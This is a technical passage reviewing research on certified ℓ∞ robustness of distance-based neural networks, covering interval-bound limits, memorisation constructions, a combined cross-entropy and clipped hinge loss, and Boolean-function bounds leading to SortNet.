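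The relaxation takes up most of the training time, because computing a general p-th power for every pair of input and weight is much slower than finding a maximum. On an RTX 3090, the original code took 0.29 seconds per training step with finite p and 0.09 seconds with infinite p. *L inf dist net v2* handles small integer values of p, such as 8, separately, which cuts those steps to 0.11 seconds. It also speeds up the other steps. With these changes, 800 epochs take about 3.7 hours.

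### The gap between attack and proof

At 8/255, the plain distance net had a PGD accuracy of 37.46% and a certified accuracy of 33.30%, a gap of 4.16 points. Networks trained on interval bounds also had small gaps, often smaller than this one, so the distance net's architecture, with its simple Lipschitz certificate, may not explain the small gap.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained IBP and CROWN-IBP networks with different values of κ, the weight of the ordinary loss on unperturbed images. The table gives κ at the end of training.

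| Network | Final κ | Clean | PGD | Certified | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance net | – | 56.80% | 37.46% | 33.30% | 4.16 |
| Hybrid | – | 50.80% | 37.06% | 35.42% | 1.64 |
| IBP | 0 | 41.57% | 31.27% | 29.19% | 2.08 |
| IBP | 0.5 | 50.99% | 31.86% | 27.32% | 4.54 |
| CROWN-IBP | 0 | 45.98% | 34.58% | 33.06% | 1.52 |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.5 | 54.53% | 34.26% | 30.45% | 3.81 |

The gap depends heavily on how much a network gives up in clean accuracy. Ending training with κ = 0.5 instead of 0 raised clean accuracy by about nine points for both interval methods, and it more than doubled the gap. At similar clean accuracy, the plain distance net's gap is nothing special. The hybrid compares better. Its clean accuracy is almost the same as that of the second IBP network, but its gap is about a third as large and its certified accuracy is eight points higher. (The 2021 comparison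 obscures this by combining the clean accuracy of the second IBP network with the other two figures of the first.)

The attacks also differed in strength: Zhang, Cai and colleagues used 20 steps of PGD, while Zhang, Chen and colleagues used 200. A longer attack can find more adversarial examples, so the gaps of the distance nets are probably somewhat overstated. The 2022 comparison found a gap of only 2.89 points for the plain distance net. Current work uses stronger attacks and verifiers. For example, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* measures accuracy under AutoAttack and verifies with α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound.

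On MNIST at ε = 0.3 the order is reversed, with a gap of 2.07 points for the plain distance net, 2.19 for the hybrid and only 0.97 for CROWN-IBP. A network can also have a small gap and still be inaccurate. A CIFAR-10 classifier that always answers "frog" has no gap, because its accuracy under any attack and its certified accuracy are both 10%.

PGD accuracy is more informative here because it is an upper bound on the accuracy any verifier can certify. It was 31.27% and 34.58% for the two interval networks with κ = 0. The hybrid's certified accuracy was 35.42%, so even a perfect verifier could not have certified either network to the same level.

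## Perfect certificates on separated data, late 2021

In early 2021, the plain distance net certified a third of the CIFAR-10 test images at ε = 8/255. It was unclear whether better training would help or whether distance nets had reached their limit. Late that year, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues answered this for the training images by proving that a distance net of roughly practical size can certify every image in its training set, provided that images of different classes are far enough apart. They also argued that ordinary networks certified with intervals can't do this, and called the difference a "fundamental advantage" of distance nets. The proof is sound, but the advantage is narrower than that phrase suggests.

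### How far apart the classes are

A labelled dataset is r-separated in the ℓ∞ norm if any two points xᵢ and xⱼ with different labels satisfy

‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖∞ > 2r.

Without this property, no classifier can be correct and robust at radius r on the whole dataset. If a cat image and a dog image are at most 2r apart, the image halfway between them lies within r of both, so a robust classifier would have to give it both labels.

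Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, named the condition (with ≥ instead of >) and measured the smallest distance between training images of different classes. Half this distance is the limit for r.

| Dataset | Smallest distance | r | Usual ε | r divided by ε |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.031 (8/255) | 3.4 |
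| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.031 (8/255) | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.005 | 18 |

On CIFAR-10, r is about 27/255, more than three times the usual ε. On MNIST, r exceeds the usual ε of 0.3 by a much smaller factor, though Yang and colleagues compared it with ε = 0.1. Test images are also separated from training images of other classes, by at least 0.220 on CIFAR-10.

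SVHN meets the condition only after three of its 73,257 training images are removed, because it contains a duplicate with conflicting labels and a very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet also has a few duplicates and noisy images. Exceptions are more common outside image data. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) reports that eight of 13 datasets were fully separated, while the worst would require removing 32% of its examples.

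### A distance net that stores the training set

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues proved that for any r-separated dataset of n points, there is a two-layer distance net with n hidden neurons whose half-margin certificate covers radius r at every point. Their proof gives the weights explicitly.

Each hidden neuron stores one training image xᵢ, with bias 0, and outputs the distance

dᵢ = ‖x − xᵢ‖∞.

The second layer has one neuron per class. The neuron for class j stores the constant C in the places that belong to training images of class j and 0 in all others, and its bias is −C. Its output is therefore

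scoreⱼ = max( |dᵢ − C| for i in class j, dᵢ for i in the other classes ) − C.

The score should depend on the smallest distance to class j, but a distance neuron takes a maximum. The constant C = 4 · maxᵢ ‖xᵢ‖∞ solves this problem. If x is a training image, no distance dᵢ exceeds C/2. The terms for class j then equal C − dᵢ and are at least C/2, so the terms for the other classes, which are at most C/2, never exceed them. Since C − dᵢ is largest where dᵢ is smallest,

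scoreⱼ = (C − min dᵢ) − C = −min dᵢ, with the minimum over class j.

The network is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts the class of the closest stored image. At a training image, the correct class has a score of 0 because the image is at distance 0 from itself. Every other class has a score below −2r because the classes are separated by more than 2r. The margin is therefore more than 2r, so the certified radius is at least r.

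For example, take the points −2, 0 and 2 on a line, with 0 in class A and the other two in class B. Here C = 8. The class A neuron stores (0, 8, 0) and the class B neuron stores (8, 0, 8). At x = 0 the distances are (2, 0, 2), so

score A = max(2, |0 − 8|, 2) − 8 = 0

score B = max(|2 − 8|, 0, |2 − 8|) − 8 = −2.

| Input | Distances to −2, 0 and 2 | Score A | Score B | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
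| −2 | 0, 2, 4 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4, 2, 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

Every margin is 2, so the network certifies all three points for every ε below 1. No classifier can do better on all three, since the points are only 2 apart.

Huster and colleagues had described a function of this kind in 2018, built from distances to stored images, but ReLU networks with a tight Lipschitz bound couldn't represent it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues conclude that a single global Lipschitz constant is enough for certification with a suitable architecture. Earlier work had suggested that certification required analysing the network around each image separately.

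For CIFAR-10, the construction needs 50,000 hidden neurons, far fewer than universal approximation would take. It has about 154 million weights, compared with 121 million parameters in the network they trained.

They also give a version with L layers, in which no hidden layer needs more than

⌈n/(L − 1)⌉ + K + 2d

neurons, where K is the number of classes and d the number of inputs. Each hidden layer computes the distances to its share of the training images. It also carries along the best score so far for each class and two copies of the image. With two copies, a neuron can measure the distance to xᵢ and ignore everything else in the layer before it. For a pixel with value v in the input and s in xᵢ, the neuron stores s − C for one copy and s + C for the other. The two terms are then C + (v − s) and C − (v − s), and the larger one is C + |v − s|. If C is large enough, this exceeds every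 unrelated term, and the bias −C removes the constant.

With six layers, as in the trained network, the formula gives 16,154 neurons per hidden layer for CIFAR-10, or about 1.1 billion weights. The trained network had 5,120 neurons per layer, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that this architecture can certify its whole training set.

### Three points that intervals cannot fully certify

The comparison with ordinary networks relies on a theorem about the same three points, which Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*. The theorem concerns ReLU networks with a single output f, which should be positive near 0 and negative near −2 and 2. No such network, whatever its depth, width or layout, lets IBP certify all three points for every ε below 1.

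ReLU networks that are robust up to this limit do exist. One of them is

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = 1 − |x|,

which is positive exactly between −1 and 1. But IBP puts the maximum of |x| at twice its true value, so its lower bound on f over [−ε, ε] is 1 − 2ε. This reaches 0 at ε = ½, half of the true radius. The published version, *The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness* (2022), calls this a paradox: every dataset has a robust classifier, but for some simple datasets intervals can't prove the robustness of any.

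The proof assumes, for contradiction, that IBP could certify some network f for every ε below 1. Then f would be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity f(−1) = f(1) = 0. Two different inputs would therefore have the same output, which Mirman and colleagues showed always makes intervals imprecise.

The example f(x) = 1 − |x| shows how. The pair (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)) is (0, 1) at x = −1 and (1, 0) at x = 1, and both pairs sum to 1. IBP keeps only a range for each number, so for the input interval [−1, 1] it works with the whole square [0, 1] × [0, 1]. The centre of this square, (½, ½), also sums to 1. Because the centre lies strictly inside the square, a narrower input interval can produce a smaller square that still contains it. The interval [−½, ½] produces [0, ½] × [0, ½], which contains (½, ½), so IBP still includes 0 as a possible output.

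Mirman and colleagues extended this argument to every ReLU network by induction over its operations. A ReLU can also make two inputs equal by setting both to 0, but it then sets everything between them to 0 as well, so the same conclusion follows. Therefore, for any network with f(−1) = f(1) = 0, the IBP range of some interval strictly inside (−1, 1) contains 0. Enlarging an input interval never shrinks its IBP range, so IBP fails at 0 for some ε below 1, which contradicts the assumption.

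### Why intervals can come arbitrarily close

Two years earlier, the same three researchers had proved a seemingly opposite result in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019). They showed that for every continuous function on a closed, bounded region and every δ > 0, there is a ReLU network that approximates the function to within δ and whose IBP bounds, on every box of inputs, go beyond the function's true range by at most δ.

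The proof cuts the function into horizontal slices of height δ/2 and builds a small network for each. Each network sums bump functions, which equal 1 on a box and fall to 0 just outside it, and clips the sum at 1. If the function lies well above the slice everywhere on an input box, some bump equals 1 on the whole input box, and IBP returns exactly 1 because the clipping removes anything the other bumps add. If the function lies well below the slice, every bump is 0 there and IBP returns exactly 0. IBP loses precision only in slices near the function's lowest and highest values on the input box. There are at most two such slices at each end, and each adds an error of at most δ/2, so the error in either bound is at most δ.

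The two theorems are compatible because they put the network and the radius in a different order. Baader, Mirman and Vechev allow a new network for each tolerance, and hence for each radius below the limit. The later theorem requires one network to work at all these radii. For the three points, consider

f(x) = 1 − 100 · ReLU(x − 0.99) − 100 · ReLU(−x − 0.99).

On [−0.99, 0.99] both ReLUs are 0, so IBP returns exactly 1. On [1.01, 2.99] and its mirror image, it returns a range from −199 to −1. IBP therefore certifies all three points at radius 0.99. At ε = 0.995, each ReLU term can reach 0.5 around the middle point, so the lower bound drops to 0 and the certificate fails. A steeper network would certify the points at radius 0.999 but fail at a slightly larger radius. As the radius approaches 1, f has to stay positive ever closer to where it must be 0, and any fixed tolerance eventually becomes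 too large.

### How much of the advantage remains

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues wrote that IBP can't achieve perfect certified robustness on the three points at ε = r, but this is incorrect under their own definition. The points are 2 apart, so they are r-separated only for r below 1, and for each such r there is a ReLU network like the one above. The same holds for any r-separated dataset. Boxes of radius r around points of different classes don't touch, so for each class there is a continuous function that equals 1 on its own boxes and 0 on the others. Networks that approximate these functions with a tolerance of ¼ have interval certificates at every point. A distance net can cover every radius up to the limit with the same weights, which a ReLU network certified by IBP can't do.

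This difference matters little in practice, because on CIFAR-10 ε = 8/255 is less than a third of r, far below the radius at which intervals must fail. For the same reason, the theorem of Mirman and colleagues only weakly explains the low certified accuracy of ordinary networks, although they offered it as an explanation. They compared a best certified accuracy of 60.5% with ordinary accuracies above 95%, but the 60.5% was at ε = 2/255, where perfect interval certificates on the training set are possible in principle.

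Distance nets have a stronger advantage in size. They need one hidden neuron per training image, whereas Baader, Mirman and Vechev gave no useful upper bound on the size of their networks. Their construction might have to place bumps on a number of boxes that grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Mirman and colleagues also proved a limit for shallow networks that applies well below the maximum radius. It concerns points spaced 2 apart on a line, with alternating labels, where the network must output exactly 1 or −1. With ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, IBP can't certify any ReLU network with one hidden layer at radius α. At α = ½, half the maximum, nine points are enough for it to fail. A distance net with one hidden layer certifies any number of such points at every radius below 1. But the limit doesn't apply to the networks people train with IBP, which have more than one hidden layer.

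The comparison also covers only one way of certifying ordinary networks. Linear bounds give the exact range of |x| here, so they certify f(x) = 1 − |x| at all three points for every ε below 1. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) proved that every convex, piecewise linear function of one variable can be written as a ReLU network that linear bounds analyse exactly.

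With two variables, linear bounds that treat each ReLU separately fail as well. No finite ReLU network can compute max(x, y) in a way that makes these bounds always exact. For example, the obvious network, y + ReLU(x − y), gets an upper bound of 1.5 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1, though the true maximum is 1. A single distance neuron can compute the maximum of two inputs, and interval arithmetic gives its exact range.

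Tighter methods that bound several ReLUs jointly can overcome this problem. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that even these methods are inexact for some networks. But adding a polynomial number of neurons can turn any ReLU network into an equivalent one for which they are exact. The joint methods take much more computation than intervals, so the distance net keeps its speed advantage.

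Interval arithmetic works well on distance nets. In the three-point example, it gives score A the range [−ε, 0] around x = 0 and score B the range [−2 − ε, −2 + ε], which don't overlap when ε is below 1. The distance neuron avoids the problem because it contains an absolute value. Mirman and colleagues note that their proof doesn't cover activations like |x|, which fall and then rise. But in their preliminary experiments, replacing ReLU with such activations made networks no easier to train or certify.

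Robustly fitting the training set isn't special to distance nets either. *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (2025) proves that ReLU networks can do it on separated data, with a width that grows only logarithmically with the number of points and a radius that doesn't shrink as points are added. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) studies how many parameters robust fitting requires under Euclidean perturbations at any given fraction of the maximum radius. Distance nets add a proof of robustness from a single forward pass.

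### From training images to new ones

The construction would work equally well with random labels, provided that images with different labels were more than 2r apart, so it doesn't show how well a distance net will classify new images. For a new image to get a certificate at radius ε, its nearest stored image of the correct class must be closer than any stored image of another class by more than 2ε, which is 16/255 at the usual CIFAR-10 radius. Separation of the training set doesn't guarantee this margin. The ℓ∞ distance between two photographs depends only on the pixel value that differs most, so two pictures of the same horse can be far apart if one edge has moved slightly. A nearest-neighbour rule based on this distance will probably generalize poorly.

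Yang and colleagues proved that if classes are separated, a classifier exists that is perfectly accurate and robust, even on new images. But their classifier measures the distance to every image that could belong to a class. They point out that it differs from a nearest-neighbour classifier built from any finite sample, and that separation measured in a sample doesn't guarantee that the classes themselves are separated.

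Learning a robust classifier can also take far more data than learning an accurate one. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) proves this for linear classifiers on a family of separated problems. The number of examples needed for robustness grows in proportion to the input dimension, while the number needed for ordinary accuracy doesn't depend on it.

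Ordinary networks can be much more robust on training images than on test images. Yang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples at ε = 0.031. Under a ten-step PGD attack, it correctly classified about 93% of the training images but only 43.51% of the test images.

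## A new training loss, late 2021

In principle, a distance net can certify every CIFAR-10 training image, but networks trained with the 2021 recipe certified far fewer. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues examined the training process and concluded that two parts of the recipe, the hinge loss and the ℓp relaxation, work against each other. Changing the loss but not the architecture raised certified accuracy at ε = 8/255 from 33.30% to 40.06%.

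### Margins that never reached the target

For each training image, the hinge loss is

max(θ − margin, 0),

where θ is the target margin, 80/255 in the 2021 recipe. When training ended, only 1.62% of the training images had reached this target. After 4,000 epochs, five times the usual number, the share was still below 2.5%.

A margin of 80/255 gives a certified radius of 40/255, five times the test radius, so these shares are less bad than they look. But the target was reachable, since the network that stores its whole training set reaches it for at least 95% of CIFAR-10 images.

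If nearly every margin is below θ, the maximum in the formula has no effect, and the average loss becomes

θ − average margin.

The constant θ doesn't affect the gradient, so training maximizes the average margin regardless of ε. But a higher average margin can certify fewer images. Suppose a network can give two images margins of 17/255 each, or 60/255 and −10/255. The equal margins certify both images at 8/255, while the unequal ones certify one image and misclassify the other. The unequal margins have the higher average, so a hinge loss with θ = 80/255 is lower for them. With θ = 20/255, the loss is lower for the equal margins.

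In tests with different targets, certified accuracy on the training images was best when θ was about 48/255 and fell at lower values, even though lowering θ should have helped. On the test images, 80/255 worked best.

### How the relaxation inflates margins

The half-margin certificate requires a 1-Lipschitz network, and during the ℓp relaxation the network is far from 1-Lipschitz. By the triangle inequality, a perturbation δ changes ‖x − w‖ₚ by at most ‖δ‖ₚ. If none of the d coordinates of δ is larger than ε, then

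‖δ‖ₚ ≤ (d · εᵖ)^(1/p) = d^(1/p) · ε.

A layer of ℓp-distance neurons is therefore d^(1/p)-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm. A neuron reaches this limit when every coordinate of x exceeds its stored value by the same amount and all the coordinates increase equally.

The factors of successive layers multiply. In the CIFAR-10 network, the first layer has 3,072 inputs and the other five have 5,120 each, so the bound for the whole network is

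3072^(1/p) × 5120^(5/p).

A network with Lipschitz constant L needs a margin above 2Lε for a certificate. The table applies this condition to the bound at ε = 8/255.

| p | Lipschitz bound | Margin needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 568 | 35.6 |
| 16 | 23.8 | 1.50 |
| 32 | 4.9 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 0.10 |
| 1000 | 1.05 | 0.066 |
| ∞ | 1 | 0.063 |

Reaching the target of 80/255 (about 0.31) does not guarantee robustness at a radius of 8/255 until p is about 32. At p = 8, it guarantees a radius of only 0.07/255, less than a tenth of one step in pixel value.

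The true Lipschitz constant could be much smaller than the bound. To check this, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues took trained networks, set p back to 8 and used PGD to look for the perturbation of size 1/255 that changed a class score the most. For the network trained with the hinge loss, the score changed by 123.5 times the size of the perturbation on average, and by 168.4 times on the most sensitive image. That average corresponds to a score change of about 0.48, more than the whole target margin. The measurement is somewhat indirect because it uses fully trained networks, while the problem arises early in training.

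Ordinary networks have the same problem with margins. Brau and colleagues plot the scores of an ordinary ResNet-56 image classifier around one CIFAR-10 photograph. The margin is 10.2 at the photograph and drops to zero within a Euclidean distance of about 0.07.

This explains why no value of θ works well. With a low target, many images reach it early, while p is small and the decision boundary is still close to them. The hinge loss then stops training on these images. When p rises, their margins shrink, and by then the gradients are too sparse to restore them. With a high target, training continues on these images, but the loss becomes the average margin. In the 4,000-epoch run, the share of images above the target dropped sharply once p began to rise and didn't recover during the rest of the relaxation.

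### The combined loss

The new loss for an image x with correct class y is

λ · CE(s · g(x), y) + min{ max(1 − margin/θ, 0), 1 },

where g(x) is the vector of class scores and CE is the cross-entropy,

CE(z, y) = log( Σᵢ exp(zᵢ) ) − z_y.

Cross-entropy keeps falling as the margin grows, however large the margin already is, so early training doesn't stop too soon when p is small. It also sends a gradient to all ten class scores, while the hinge loss sends one only to the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class.

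The factor s makes cross-entropy usable with such small margins. An ordinary network can enlarge its scores by enlarging the weights of its last layer, but a distance net can't because it doesn't multiply by its weights. Suppose the correct class leads each of the nine others by 16/255, the margin needed to certify robustness at 8/255. With s = 1, cross-entropy gives the correct class a probability of 10.6%, barely better than a random guess. With s = 100, the same scores give 98.3%. Training starts with s = 1 and adjusts it along with the weights. The finished network doesn't need s, because multiplying all scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

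The other term is the clipped hinge loss. It is 0 for margins of θ or more, rises to 1 as the margin falls to 0, and stays at 1 for all misclassified images. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues give three reasons for the clipping:

- Cross-entropy already trains the network to classify images correctly.
- Late in training, when gradients are sparse, a misclassified image has little chance of becoming robust, so the effort is better spent on images that are already correct.
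- Certified accuracy counts an image as either certified or not, and a loss that levels off at both ends is closer to such a count.

Training shifts from cross-entropy to the clipped hinge loss as the weight λ falls. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, λ is 0.1 and p is 8 for the first 100 epochs. Over the next 1,150 epochs, p rises exponentially to 1000 and λ falls exponentially to 0.0005. In the last 50 epochs, p is infinite and λ is 0, so only the clipped hinge loss remains.

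The optimizer, Adam, also needs unusual settings. It divides each gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size plus a small constant, normally 10⁻⁸. At large p, most gradients are so close to zero that this constant would dominate the sum and the weights would hardly move, so the recipe uses 10⁻¹⁰. The recipe also shortens the period over which Adam averages past gradients to about a tenth of the default, because gradients from when p was much smaller are misleading.

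Two earlier adversarial training methods, TRADES and MMA, had already combined cross-entropy with a robustness term, though for other reasons. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) reports that, for Lipschitz networks in general, parameters such as the scale of the scores and the target margin control the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Later losses for Euclidean robustness are also designed to focus training on the images where it helps most. Brau and colleagues describe one from 2025 that focuses less on images whose margins are already well above the target.

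### Results

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues kept the 2021 architecture, dropped the ℓp weight decay, and tuned only θ and the values of λ at the start and end of the relaxation. They report the median of eight runs. The table compares their certified accuracy with that of the best ordinary networks among their baselines, excluding randomized smoothing.

| Test | Hinge loss | New loss | Best ordinary network |
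| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 97.70% | 97.95% | 97.95% (IBP, Shi and colleagues) |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 92.64% | 93.20% | 93.10% (IBP, Shi and colleagues) |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 50.94% | 54.12% | 60.5% (COLT) |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 33.30% | 40.06% | 34.97% (IBP, Shi and colleagues) |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 16/255 | 19.28% | 29.04% | 24.48% (IBP, Shi and colleagues) |

At 8/255, the plain distance net now also beat the hybrid with an ordinary network on top, which had reached 35.42% certified accuracy. The plain net's clean accuracy fell from 56.80% to 54.30%, but its accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack rose from 36.19% to 41.84%. So most of the gain in certified accuracy came from a more robust network, and only about one point came from a smaller gap between PGD and certified accuracy.

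The longer schedule of 1,300 epochs explains little of the improvement. With the original 800 epochs, the new loss still reached 39.61%.

Later work has slightly exceeded the 2021 figure of 40.06%. The group's next design, SortNet, reached 40.39% in 2022. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, raised SortNet to 41.78% by adding artificially generated training images.

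Altstidl and colleagues also trained the plain distance net. Without extra images, its certified accuracy was only 34.25% and its clean accuracy was 57.34%. Both figures are close to those of the hinge recipe, so the team may have used the older loss. They cite the paper with the new loss but don't explain the shortfall. Their training set-up seems sound otherwise, since their run of SortNet on the original data came within 0.7 points of the published result.

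### Which parts of the loss matter

An ablation on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 compares the new loss with simpler ones, each with its own best settings.

| Loss | Clean | Certified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hinge | 56.80% | 33.30% |
| Scaled cross-entropy | 55.58% | 33.23% |
| Scaled cross-entropy, with θ subtracted from the correct class's score | 53.37% | 34.91% |
| Cross-entropy and clipped hinge, λ fixed at 0.02 | 53.51% | 39.24% |
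| Cross-entropy and clipped hinge, λ falling from 0.1 to 0 | 54.30% | 40.06% |

Cross-entropy and the clipped hinge loss do well only when combined. Replacing the hinge loss with cross-entropy alone gained nothing, so a better start to training isn't enough. The clipped hinge loss alone reaches only 10% accuracy, because it provides no gradient for misclassified images and an untrained network misclassifies most of them. Nobody tested cross-entropy with an unclipped hinge loss, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the clipping.

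Letting λ fall during training adds less than a point but makes training more reliable. With λ fixed at 0.005, five runs had a standard deviation of 2.64 points. With a falling λ, all 20 combinations of start and end values gave more than 39%.

The new loss also works with a lower target. Certified accuracy on the training images is now highest when the target θ is close to 16/255, as expected from the theory, and its peak is ten points higher than before. On test images the best target is 48/255, presumably because margins tend to be smaller on new images. But the lower target accounts for only a small part of the improvement. With the old target of 80/255, training with the new loss still gives a certified test accuracy of 38.31%.

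The network's Lipschitz constant at p = 8 is about the same with either loss. Measured with PGD, it averaged 121.5 with the new loss and 123.5 with the hinge loss. The new loss therefore makes training work better despite the inflated margins, but does not prevent them.

### Does the method suit large radii?

On CIFAR-10, the new loss gained 3.2 points at 2/255, 6.8 at 8/255 and 9.8 at 16/255. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues attribute the larger gains at larger radii to the hinge loss, which they say trains especially poorly for large ε. The clean accuracies support this explanation. A loss that ignores ε should produce much the same network for every radius, and the hinge recipe's clean accuracy fell only from 56.80% at 8/255 to 55.05% at 16/255. With the new loss, it fell from 54.30% to 48.50%, as expected if the network gives up some accuracy for larger margins.

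They also argue that distance nets themselves are best suited to large perturbations. In their view, the Lipschitz property helps little at a small radius such as 2/255, where distance nets are harder to optimize and generalize less well than ordinary networks.

The CIFAR-10 results fit this pattern. The distance net leads by about five points at the two larger radii and trails by more than six at 2/255. It trails there against COLT, which is far slower to certify and does much worse than the distance net at 8/255. The distance net beats IBP, as trained by Shi and colleagues, at all three radii, including by 1.3 points at 2/255. On MNIST, the differences are too small to show a trend.

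At radius 2/255, the distance net's main weakness is its clean accuracy. It has 60.61% clean, 54.28% PGD and 54.12% certified accuracy, so a perfect verifier could raise its certified accuracy by at most 0.16 points. COLT has 78.4% clean accuracy, and its certified accuracy of 60.5% almost equals the distance net's clean accuracy. Ordinary networks benefit much more from a smaller radius. When the radius shrinks from 16/255 to 2/255, the clean accuracy of Shi and colleagues' networks rises from 36.65% to 66.84%, but the distance net's rises only from 48.50% to 60.61%.

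A certificate needs a margin of 32/255 at a radius of 16/255 but only 4/255 at 2/255, so the smaller radius should be easier for a 1-Lipschitz network, and the Lipschitz constraint is unlikely to cause this. Trouble with training or generalization is more plausible. At 2/255 the best target margin was 20/255, five times what a certificate needs, compared with two and a half times at 16/255. But Zhang, Jiang and colleagues don't report accuracy on the training images at 2/255, which would help to distinguish a training problem from poor generalization.

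Another possible cause is that the distance net, unlike the ordinary networks, has no convolutions. SortNet has none either and is also 1-Lipschitz, but Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) report 65.96% clean and 56.67% certified accuracy for it at 2/255. So at least part of the distance net's weakness at small radii comes from the neuron itself or the way it trains.

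## Boolean functions, order statistics and SortNet, 2022

By late 2021, distance nets had the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, but it was unclear why they did so much better than earlier Lipschitz networks such as MaxMin networks, which also preserve gradients and have a universal approximation theorem. In 2022, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues traced the difference to simple logical operations such as AND and OR, which distance neurons represent exactly but weighted sums under an ℓ∞ constraint represent badly. They then designed SortNet, whose neurons use all the differences between the input and a stored vector, sorted by size, instead of only the largest.

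### Robust classifiers for zeros and ones

A Boolean function takes d inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 0 or 1. AND returns 1 if all its inputs are 1, and OR returns 1 if at least one is. The possible inputs are the corners of a d-dimensional cube, and the ℓ∞ distance between any two corners is 1. A nearest-neighbour classifier therefore has a margin of 1 at every corner, however the corners are labelled, which gives the best possible certified radius, 1/2.

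Zhang, Jiang and colleagues compare this with what they call a standard Lipschitz network. Each neuron computes a weighted sum, with absolute weights adding up to at most 1, and applies a 1-Lipschitz activation to it. They prove that for AND, OR and every other non-constant function that depends only on the number of ones, there is a set of corners where such a network can't certify a radius above 1/(2d) at every corner, where d is the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, the limit is 0.005 instead of 0.5. This limit holds for any depth, width or choice of 1-Lipschitz activation.

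### The argument for AND with two inputs

The corner (1, 1) has label 1, and moving to either of its neighbours, (0, 1) or (1, 0), changes the label to 0.

1. A neuron in the first layer computes σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b) with |w₁| + |w₂| ≤ 1. The move to (0, 1) changes only x₁, so it changes the neuron's output by at most |w₁|. The move to (1, 0) changes it by at most |w₂|. Over both moves, the changes add up to at most 1.
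2. A neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of such outputs, and its absolute weights also add up to at most 1. Since the changes in each of its inputs add up to at most 1 over both moves, so do the changes in its output. This carries over from layer to layer until it reaches the class scores.
3. There are two class scores, so their changes over both moves add up to at most 2. On at least one of the moves, the two scores together change by at most 1.
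4. On that move, the lead of class 1 at (1, 1) turns into a lead of class 0 at the neighbour. The two margins therefore add up to at most 1, so one of them is at most 1/2, and its certified radius is at most 1/4.

A linear network reaches this limit. Let s = (x₁ + x₂)/2 − 3/4, with s as the score of class 1 and −s as the score of class 0. Then s is 1/4 at (1, 1) and −1/4 at both neighbours, so the margin is 1/2 at all three points.

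With d inputs, the corner of all ones has d neighbours, but the changes in each score over the d moves to those neighbours add up to at most 1. On at least one move, the two scores together change by at most 2/d, so one margin is at most 1/d and its certified radius is at most 1/(2d). For AND and OR, d + 1 corners are enough to prove this. For other functions, such as a majority vote, the proof can need exponentially many corners. For any of these functions, d + 1 corners are enough to prove the slightly weaker limit of 1/d.

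The theorem limits what the margin can prove, and the classifier itself may be more robust. For example, change the score to

s = (x₁ + x₂)/4 − |x₁ − x₂|/4 − 1/4 = min(x₁, x₂)/2 − 1/4.

A standard Lipschitz network with the activation |x| can compute this in two layers. The margins at the three corners are still 1/2, so the certified radius is still 1/4. But the prediction changes only where the smaller input crosses 1/2, so the robust radius is 1/2, which is the best possible.

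Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that their theorem explains why earlier Lipschitz networks failed on MNIST, where most pixels are close to 0 or 1. This is plausible but doesn't follow from the theorem. The limit is low for AND because each move changes a different input. For n pairs of images with opposite labels, the same argument limits the radius to D/(2n), where D is the largest total change in any one pixel across the pairs. For AND, D is 1 and n is d. Two handwritten digits usually differ in many pixels at once, and if every pair differed fully in some shared pixel, D would equal n and the limit would be 1/2, which is no restriction.

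### Approximating the k-th largest entry

The k-th order statistic of a vector is its k-th largest entry. If every entry is 0 or 1, the k-th order statistic is 1 exactly when at least k entries are 1, so the largest entry corresponds to OR and the smallest to AND. Sorting is 1-Lipschitz, so every order statistic is too.

Standard Lipschitz networks can't approximate these functions. For any such network with d ≥ 2 inputs between 0 and 1, and any k, there is a point where the network's output differs from the k-th largest entry by at least

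1/2 − 1/(2d).

For the larger of two entries, the proof uses the moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and to (0, 1). The network's changes on these moves add up to at most 1, so on one of the moves the network changes by at most 1/2, while the true maximum changes by 1. The errors at the two ends of that move therefore add up to at least 1/2, so at least one of the errors is 1/4 or more. The linear function (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1/4 again reaches this limit, since its error is never more than 1/4.

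A network that ignores its input and always outputs 1/2 has an error of at most 1/2. The best standard Lipschitz network could lower this only to about 0.4998 for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image. Any such network is also off by at least 1/20 everywhere in some cube with a half-width of at least 1/20.

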